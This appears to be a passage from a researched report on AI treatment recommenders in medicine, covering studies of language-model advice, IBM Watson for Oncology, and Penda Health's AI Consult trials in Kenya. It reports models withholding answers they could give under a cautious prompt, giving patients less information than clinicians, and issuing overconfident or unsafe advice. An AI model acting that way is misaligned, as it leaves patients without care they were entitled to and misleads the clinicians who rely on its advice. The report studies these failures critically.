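A more radical remedy is to give the evidence for and against each treatment without recommending one, so that the physician has no answer to copy. None of the experiments described here tested this on physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues came closest with a chart that ranked five treatments by the model's score and showed how often clinicians had chosen each, but they kept the recommendation on the screen. Clinicians found the cases harder with the chart than without AI, perhaps because they had more to consider. Some liked seeing what other clinicians did, while others worried that it would lead novices to repeat common mistakes.

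Software that recommends nothing can still influence physicians by selecting which evidence they see. Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that such software is easier to ignore, which could reduce the benefit to patients. A fair trial would give physicians the same evidence with and without a recommendation, make some of that evidence wrong, and include patients whose stated priorities favor different treatments.

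### What final authority requires

A physician has real authority over a treatment decision only if there is enough time to disagree with the recommender. Festor and colleagues planned for about seven minutes per patient and did not rush anyone. On a busy ward, a physician may have to judge the advice between other tasks, and the pathology results suggest that time pressure makes people rely on it more.

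The physician also needs information from outside the software, including the patient's own account, an examination, the treatments the software left out and the limits of its data. To detect systematic errors, physicians need the hospital to give them regular comparisons of predictions with results, including results for patients who did not have the recommended treatment, because no individual physician can collect this information.

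A physician with the power to change the plan should be able to reject a recommendation, change the dose, delay part of the treatment, choose something that is not on the list, or call a colleague. Junior physicians in London often called a colleague, but this option would be of little use on a night shift with no senior physician to call. The surgeon must also be able to change the plan because the patient wants something else, even if the prediction is correct.

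Finally, physicians should not be penalized for disagreeing with the recommender. Fear of liability or pressure from an employer could deter them. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of trial interviews in which most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, but cost pressure emerged as one risk to it. A hospital could create such pressure by setting a target for how often physicians accept the advice. If most overrides concern safe recommendations, as the London figures imply, a manager could easily mistake overrides for stubbornness and discourage the ones that protect patients.

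## Tests of the treatment advice that language models give

Letting physicians make the final decision protects patients less when errors in the advice are hard to see. Much of the advice physicians and patients now read comes from general-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which work quite differently from the knee program in Austin.

### How a language model produces a list of options

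The knee program estimates a patient's chance of improvement from the results of earlier operations. A language model has no separate model of outcomes. It writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, calculating the probability of each possible next piece and choosing one. Developers train it to predict text in a large collection of documents, then adjust it towards answers that people or automated graders prefer. If a surgeon asks about our patient, the model writes the sort of answer this training makes likely, which may well be a sound summary of guidelines and trials.

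A language model's probabilities describe which word comes next, so a 90% probability for "surgery" does not mean that surgery has a 90% chance of helping. A model asked for that chance may write "75%", but it produces the number in the same way as the rest of the sentence. As with the knee program's estimates, only patients' results could show whether such numbers are calibrated, meaning that they match how often patients improve. Most tests instead compare models' advice with guidelines or experts' opinions. A developer can also connect a language model to a predictive model and have it report that model's estimate, which is as reliable as the predictive model.

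A language model may recommend a treatment that it rates poorly. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 invented mental health cases. They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments as first choices for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent). GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the 41 models, identified the treatments each answer recommended, and human coders checked a sample. Models mostly recommended treatments they rated well, but 3% to 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had rated below zero.

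Many of these recommendations came with sensible conditions. Deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder had an average rating of −1.8, yet 95% of answers to a question about procedures recommended it, nearly always for patients whose illness had not responded to other treatment. Software that extracted only the treatment names would omit this condition, so a patient might see brain surgery listed beside talking therapy.

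Language models may offer little variety even when asked for several options. UA.News' *AI tends to recommend expensive branded drugs* describes a study in which Daiju Ueda's team gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an active ingredient and asked for up to three approved products containing it. On average, 5.5 products were available, but a single product accounted for 97.5% of first choices. The models favored brands that were prominent online. Because the products shared an ingredient, this preference mainly affects what patients and insurers pay.

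### Definite advice on too little evidence

A physician who lacks an important test result can order the test before recommending a treatment. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether four language models also hold off on recommendations when information is missing. Each model answered 300 medical questions, many with information removed, under two prompts. One asked only for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the available and missing evidence, judge whether the available evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not.

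A fifth model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers. It counted an answer as overconfident if the answer gave a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient or contradictory information without noting the uncertainty or requesting the missing information. The evidence prompt cut the share of overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. To measure the prompt's drawbacks, Afrasyab also compared the two prompts on cases with complete information, where the model should have been able to name the diagnosis.

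| Model | Overconfident, ordinary prompt | Overconfident, evidence prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |

Overall, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The four models' average loss was only 19 points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash must have accounted for a disproportionate share of the cases. A clinic using GPT-5.5 would get the extra caution with almost no loss of correct diagnoses, while one using Gemini 3.5 Flash would get a tool that declines to answer most questions it could have answered. No physician checked the grading of the diagnoses.

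The reported share of overconfident answers is certainly too high. In a sample of 120 answers, GPT-5.4-nano rated 44% unsafe, while a majority of the physicians who reviewed them rated 6.7% unsafe. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the main set of answers, the improvement from the prompt fell from 24.7 points to 13.1. The prompt probably makes models more careful, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how often models give dangerous advice.

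Afrasyab also used a prompt with the same headings to tell the models to commit to a definite answer. The rate of overconfident answers rose to 79.8%, from 46.7% with the ordinary prompt on the same questions. A recommender that must always name one treatment gives its model much the same instruction. But the test removed only medical information, not facts such as who could look after the knee patient's husband.

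### Who asks, and in what words

Flathers and colleagues wrote each case as a clinician's note, a relative's message and a patient's message. One case concerned binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When the question was just what the model would recommend, 92% of answers to clinicians included the drug, compared with 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When the question was about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. Patients were therefore much less likely to be told about this option if they didn't already know to ask about drugs.

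Some of this difference may be justified. The clinician's note always named the diagnosis, while most of the other messages only described symptoms, and lisdexamfetamine is risky in some other eating disorders. The comparison can't separate caution about an uncertain diagnosis from a tendency to tell patients less.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded patient descriptions while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant. Five models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who read the original version. GPT-4o got 91.7% of the original cases right, slightly more than individual physicians did, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage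 points when the description was more emotional or colloquial.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts of a case, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. Averaged over all the rewrites, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and two other models lost 13 to 14, while physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way was bound to make physicians look consistent, but it doesn't explain why some models changed so much more than others. All five models are old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

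### Care plans that cost three times as much

In October 2026 the press reported that AI care plans cost about three times as much as physicians' plans, based on *Comparative cost of care recommended by large language models versus treating physicians*, by Aran, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), 20 general-purpose models wrote plans from 200 anonymized notes of outpatient and emergency visits. Other models extracted the orders from these plans and from the physicians' own, then priced them at 2026 Medicare rates. The average per visit was $314 for the models' plans and $97 for the physicians'.

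Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи* reports that tests accounted for $105 of the $217 gap, that referrals accounted for nearly all the rest, and that the prices excluded drugs. Physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the cases. The AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those cases, depending on the model.

These are prices for suggested care, and no patient was billed. The physicians had examined the patients and could decide to wait, while the models had only the notes and there was no penalty for listing another blood test. The physicians' plans are also an imperfect standard, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines in suggesting something the physician had left out. The study therefore shows that the models suggested more than the physicians did, but not how much of the excess was waste. Telling the models to be extremely reluctant to spend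 money made their plans much smaller, though the plans still cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians'. The models' suggestions therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the patient's needs.

Models can advise against unnecessary care when a case depends on one well-known question. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) describes an Israeli study of six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against needless medical procedures. The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and withheld necessary care in 0.6%. Another AI system graded the answers and physicians checked them. Most errors concerned thyroid ultrasound and routine ECGs. Where medical opinion was divided, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80%, so a patient who asked only one of them would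 not learn that there is a dispute.

Shorter lists of recommendations are not necessarily safer. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Twenty-nine specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions as helpful or harmful. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a blood test or follow-up appointment. An imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing did worse than every model, and moderately cautious models were safer than those that were very cautious or not cautious enough. The number of suggestions, or their total price, is a poor measure of quality unless someone has judged each suggestion.

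### Medication reviews in the NHS

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, the real coded records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model looked for medication problems and proposed what to do about them. An experienced clinician assessed the results, including each suggestion.

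The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It identified all the issues correctly for 121 of these patients and also proposed the right intervention for 71 of the 121. It correctly flagged no problem in 59 of the 71 patients who had none. The model's answers were therefore fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but for only 71 of the 206 who had a problem (34%).

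Most of the other answers were partly right. The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had acted on them without checking. Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, such as a mistake about what a drug contained. More often, the model applied a general rule to a patient it did not suit. For example, it recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease restart all four kinds of heart medication she had stopped nine months earlier. The clinician considered this inappropriate at her stage of life, when comfort may matter more than prevention. The model had no information about her goals, because the records contained no free-text notes, but it could have recommended asking about them.

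The true rate of correct answers may be lower, because the single clinician saw the model's answer while reviewing each record and may have been inclined to agree. The answers also varied when the researchers ran the model again on the same records, and patients it had first left unflagged stayed unflagged only 63% of the time. Adding a line that gave the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black did not change average scores. The study tested only open-weight models, and stronger ones have appeared since.

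### Labels for built-in values

The advice to the 80-year-old woman puts prevention ahead of comfort, although nobody chose that priority for her. In the 2026 paper *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School proposed that clinical AI should carry a label describing such priorities. The University of Minnesota announced the paper in *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* One of its examples is a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer advises waiting. Both answers are medically defensible, and the man cannot see whose interests shaped the one he gets.

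To fill in the label, researchers would test each system on cases where values conflict, such as a patient's wish to refuse treatment and the duty to prevent harm. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer the same cases. The label could then show whether a system tends to recommend aggressive treatment, and whether its answers match those of insurers more often than those of patients. It would separate values about money and resources from values about an individual's care. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had built the system to take a particular viewpoint.

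A label like this would give the knee surgeon a specific reason for caution, for example that the software tends to favor operating. The label would not make the software value-flexible, since our patient may disagree with most other patients. It would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the model or a hospital rewrote the prompt.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, made a first attempt to collect data for such labels. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each advised on one cancer case and one heart case. Basu varied the preference the patient stated, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, and also tested the cases with no stated preference. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2.0.

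When patients stated a preference, every answer acknowledged it, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. (The article calls this 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but on a scale that spans four points it is 13% to 27%.) DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, and Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time. A sentence such as "given your preference for fewer side effects" therefore does not prove that the preference changed the advice.

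A small shift can be appropriate. One of the patients had chest discomfort, and a preference for natural remedies is a poor reason to skip a heart test. Basu tried several prompts to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Having it list the patient's values first did not help, but having it score each treatment against those values raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or one more statement out of eight. The experiment used only two cases and no physician judged the recommendations, so it is more useful as a trial of the method than as a measurement of the models.

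### What a written case leaves out

Test cases give a language model relevant facts that have already been selected. In an Oxford trial reported in InfoCom's *Τα γλωσσικά μοντέλα αποτυγχάνουν να βοηθήσουν τους ασθενείς στη λήψη ιατρικών αποφάσεων* (2026), 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and others with their usual sources, such as a web search. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and made no better decisions than people using their usual sources. They often did not know what to tell the model, and its answers mixed good and bad suggestions. Neither exam scores nor tests with AI-simulated patients had predicted these results. The trial used models that are now old, including GPT-4o, but a newer model's exam score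 would not show whether the problem has gone.

Agreement with a guideline can also be a poor predictor of patients' outcomes. ecancer reports on a study that compared models' advice with the treatment that people with liver cancer received. Among patients with advanced disease, survival was worse when the treatment matched the advice more closely. According to The ASCO Post, physicians departed from the guidelines for patients whose livers still worked well. Those patients might have lived longer anyway, so the result does not prove that following the advice would shorten lives. But the physicians would have scored lower on a benchmark that rewarded agreement with the guideline, because they took liver function into account.

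In a consultation, the patient can also reply. The knee patient might mention her husband only after hearing how long recovery takes, or ask for a scan because a neighbor had one. The Israeli researchers gave their models single questions. They next plan to test whether models still advise against an unnecessary test when a worried patient insists on it.

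## What happened in working clinics

Clinicians have treated real patients with advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology and from AI Consult, a tool that the clinic chain Penda Health uses in Kenya. Watson gave oncologists a graded list of treatments. AI Consult critiques the plan a clinician is writing. Researchers who studied Watson mostly counted how often doctors agreed with it, while those who studied AI Consult also counted clinicians' errors and followed patients after the visit.

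### Whose judgment Watson passed on

Watson marked treatments green, amber or red. According to *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (2019), a Korean study of stomach cancer, green treatments were recommended and had strong evidence behind them, while amber treatments were suitable alternatives to consider, based on clinical judgment. Red treatments had strong evidence against them or a specific reason not to use them.

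*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, reported that Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Watson searched the literature for studies to display beside a recommendation, but the physicians had decided what it would recommend, and they did not train it on which patients had lived longer. An IBM sales representative, however, claimed that Watson could even find new approaches to cancer care.

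The reporters sat in on a training session where three oncologists had to decide what Watson should advise when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon pointed out that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and the radiation oncologist wondered whether a treatment without evidence could be green, but they still had to settle on colors. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the method by saying that long experience is the next best thing to randomized trials. His argument is fair for a small hospital with no specialist, provided its doctors know whose experience they are getting. A department head at a Florida hospital that used Watson told patients that the system was like "a worldwide consultation".

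McDougall objected on ethical grounds that Watson ranked treatments by survival, whatever the patient wanted. If STAT's account is right, Watson instead ranked them by what these physicians would have preferred for such a patient, a hidden standard that is harder to specify.

In July 2018 Fortune (2018) reported that STAT had seen internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, and that no patients had been harmed. According to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented cases. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date. In a reply reported by Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering said the unsafe advice probably arose during IBM's testing and never reached actual patients.

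IBM has since withdrawn the product, apparently at least in part for commercial reasons. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, reported that Watson had neither transformed industries nor made IBM rich, and that the company had settled on more modest plans. STAT had already found several reasons for hospitals to hesitate: Watson cost $200 to $1,000 per patient, its trainers struggled to keep up with new research, and doctors abroad complained that it favored American patients and practice. The withdrawal doesn't show that Watson's advice harmed anyone.

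### What agreement with local doctors fails to show

Most of the published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson's recommendations were compatible with the local doctors' choices. STAT reported rates ranging from about 33%, in an unpublished study at a Danish hospital that then decided not to buy the system, to as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Rates varied even for the same disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (2021) found 91% agreement among 250 patients in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (2020) found 66.9% among 175 patients.

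These figures depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In the study of 175 patients, the doctors' choice was in Watson's green group for 44.0% and in its amber group for 22.9%. Researchers usually counted both as agreement. A longer list of acceptable treatments also made agreement more likely. If Watson marked four of six possible treatments green or amber, a doctor who picked one of the six at random would agree with it two-thirds of the time.

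Disagreement can also come from differences in national drug approvals and have little to do with medical judgment. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (2020) found that Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' treatments for 73.3% of 165 Chinese patients with lung cancer. In 28 of the other 44 cases, the doctors had prescribed a drug approved in China but not in the United States, so Watson didn't include it. Counting those cases as agreement would raise the rate to 90%.

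Even perfect agreement would not show that Watson helped. The doctors and the software could share the same mistake, and a doctor who had already chosen a treatment learns nothing new from seeing it marked in green. Disagreement alone did not show who was right. A high agreement rate also doesn't show whether anyone asked the patients what they wanted. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch protocol from 2018, rejected simple agreement as a measure. Researchers would instead compare Watson with the national guideline treatment by treatment, on a scale from −2 to +2. The scores would show how serious a disagreement was, but they would not reflect the patient's preferences either.

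### Harmful advice in Kenya, and what became of it

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a physician. In February 2024 Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, a button in its record system that sent the visit notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and returned advice. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mostly pressed the button for difficult or unclear cases.

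This version is the source of a worrying statistic. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, write that harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of Kenyan encounters, and that clinicians at least partly adopted them in 59% of those cases. The original figures are from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115. They judged that clinicians had adopted it fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. That makes 67 of 115, or 58%. (The 59% comes from adding two rounded percentages.)

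Penda's clinical quality team then checked the patients' follow-up records and any safety reports, and found that none of the 115 recommendations had led to a bad outcome. This is reassuring, but the team worked for the company that introduced the tool and could find only recorded harm.

The 115 cases labeled "harmful" also varied in severity. The reviewers rated 78 as minor concerns and 37 as major, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the major ones. A later audit found that many of the major cases were matters of judgment. Most involved omissions, for example when the model endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down, advice the clinician could "adopt" by doing nothing.

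In the article, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Following a correction takes work, since the clinician has to change the plan and perhaps call the patient back, while following advice that endorses an existing mistake requires no change. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that clinicians prefer bad advice. Still, in 362 visits they kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

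Some of the model's errors came from a lack of local context. It interpreted "FGC" as female genital circumcision, but Penda's clinicians use the abbreviation for "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower levels are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

### Fewer errors in the records

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask it for help. The new version runs whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and patients do not see its output. A green mark means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the plan unchanged.

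*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda had assigned them at random within each clinic. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

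Those are relative reductions. The article also reports that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the raters still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where the clinician had AI. They also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error.

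The software alone does not explain the result. In the first month, a red alert was left unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, and the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who were not shown them. Treatment errors hardly fell. Penda then coached clinicians, recruited enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%. They also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts.

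OpenAI paid for the study, and its authors included several OpenAI employees as well as employees of Penda. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### Better plans, similar outcomes

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the new version of AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety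 problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the raw figures. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, treated 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If patients at such clinics did worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would hide a benefit, though the data can't establish that there was one.

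A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the AI group's diagnoses and 1.71 times as great for its treatment plans. The panel did not know which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Plans can improve without a visible change in outcomes because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of the treatment plan. In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented about 72 of roughly 570 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. As a rough estimate, if one error in 40 led to a treatment failure within two weeks, errors would cause about 14 of the 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and preventing 72 errors would prevent about two. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from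 20 failures to 10. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear, since a patient with untreated high blood pressure may feel well for years. But the trial found no improvement in care for the long-term conditions it checked either. Clinicians with AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it, and they used antibiotics correctly about as often as clinicians without it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

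The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, though it was too small to rule out rare harms. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help.

### When the reviewer has met the patient

Another possible explanation for better plans and unchanged outcomes is that the plans were not as good as they looked to reviewers. A reviewer who has only the record can check whether the treatment fits the recorded symptoms, but can't notice a symptom the clinician missed.

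In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the care. Afterwards, the physician judged both of the health worker's plans without knowing which the model had influenced. The analysis of these judgments covers 491 patients, because an error in the record system spoiled the random order of the plans for the others.

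The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

After reading the comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

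The experiment also measured how well health workers filter advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In the simulated ward described earlier, intensive care physicians stopped most of the extreme doses, but these health workers had less training and the advice they received was rarely as obviously wrong.

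Incomplete notes were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

The Nigerian result doesn't overturn the Kenyan ones. It comes from a working paper whose main standard is physicians' opinions, which can be wrong. The Nigerian health workers knew they would not be treating the patients, and said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. Penda's clinical officers in Kenya, by contrast, routinely treat patients on their own, and Penda had spent months adapting its tool to local guidelines. But the Kenyan reviewers worked from written records, so part of the improvement they saw may have been in the record-keeping rather than the care.

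### How often clinicians override the advice, and why

The override rate at Penda depends on what counts as an override. With the button version, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of the visits that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, though some of those visits needed no changes. With the automatic version, 20% of visits in the 2025 study ended with a red alert unresolved. In the 2026 trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

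Clinicians ignored the advice for several reasons. Some felt confident about a familiar case. Others stopped trusting the tool after it suggested a drug or test that their clinic did not have. The timing of the advice was also a problem. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, and that clinicians felt awkward taking back something they had just explained. The tool was also slow early in the rollout, so its advice could arrive after the decision.

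An override rate on its own can't separate these reasons. Clinicians at two clinics could each override 60 of 100 alerts. At one, the overridden alerts might recommend a scan that the clinic can't perform, so the clinicians are right to dismiss them. At the other, the alerts might identify real drug interactions that tired clinicians click past. The first clinic needs better alerts, while the second needs more time or staff. Overriding an alert is also good judgment when the alert is sound for most patients but wrong for the one being treated.

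Korom and colleagues compared the color of the tool's last response with the independent physicians' ratings, which helps tell these cases apart. The table shows the share of visits in which those physicians found an error.

| Last response | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colors were clearly informative, so ignoring every red alert would have been a mistake. But when clinicians left a red alert about treatment unresolved, the physicians found no treatment error in about a third of cases, and many of those overrides were probably justified. A third of the treatments marked green also contained an error. The colors made no reliable difference for decisions about which tests to order.

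The experts in the 2026 trial judged the clinicians more harshly. They rated 92% of the advice in red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. Clinicians had rejected only 23.2% of the alerts outright, so at least two-thirds of the responses the experts criticized came from clinicians who had followed at least some of the advice. The experts presumably thought many of them should have followed it more fully. But if a clinician followed only part of the advice because the patient could not afford a test or did not want a referral, and did not write that down, the response would have looked careless.

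A low override rate can also be misleading. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved, and the tool read only what they typed. Clinicians could therefore clear an alert by improving the note without changing the care, and the ranking gave them an incentive to do so. Korom and colleagues do not report that anyone did this.

### What patients saw and could refuse

Watson showed several options to oncologists, who chose which ones to mention to their patients. AI Consult comments on the clinician's own plan, and the Nigerian health workers were instructed not to discuss diagnoses with patients. None of these systems gave patients a set of treatments to compare. The knee program in Austin did give patients information about their options, but the evidence for it comes from a trial at a single clinic. Other systems in routine use may show patients their options, but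 we can't learn from the research on Watson and AI Consult what happens when they do.

The two studies of AI Consult provide little evidence about how often patients refuse AI. In the 2026 trial, researchers told patients during the consent process that a tool with AI would assist clinicians, and 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined to take part. Some of them may have objected to the follow-up calls or the use of their data rather than to AI. For the 2025 study, the ethics committee accepted Penda's general consent form and required no separate consent. In both studies, access to AI Consult depended on which clinician was logged in, and neither article describes a way for patients to have it switched off.

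Neither article reports how often patients declined a treatment, test or referral. Penda's main measure of whether clinicians used the tool well was the share of visits that ended with a red alert. If a patient refused a referral that the tool had flagged as urgent, the visit could end with a red alert and count against the clinician who respected that decision.

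## What patients and clinicians say they want

With most treatment recommenders, the software advises and a clinician decides. In November 2026, the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America published two US surveys relevant to whether people accept this arrangement, one of 5,330 adults and one of 1,007 clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of the adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

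The survey also covered two narrower tasks, reviewing images such as X-rays and choosing medication based on the person's medical history. The table shows the share who would be comfortable.

| Who decides | Images | Medication |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI, but a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

People were at least as comfortable when an AI decided and a doctor could step in as when a doctor decided with an AI's help. They may not mind who goes first, or they may not have noticed the difference. Their answers changed a great deal only when no doctor was involved.

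Of the clinicians, 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with the override arrangement. Thompson describes this as a 20-point gap from the 56% of the national sample who were comfortable with it, but the two figures measure different things. If every clinician's patients resembled the national sample, all the clinicians should have said "most", and nearly two-thirds did not. However, 56% is a narrow majority, so a clinician whose patients were slightly warier than average would have been right to say no.

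### The same public, asked differently

Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that seems to contradict Gallup's. In Pew's survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Gallup's question included a doctor who could overrule the AI, while Pew asked about respondents' own doctors using it.

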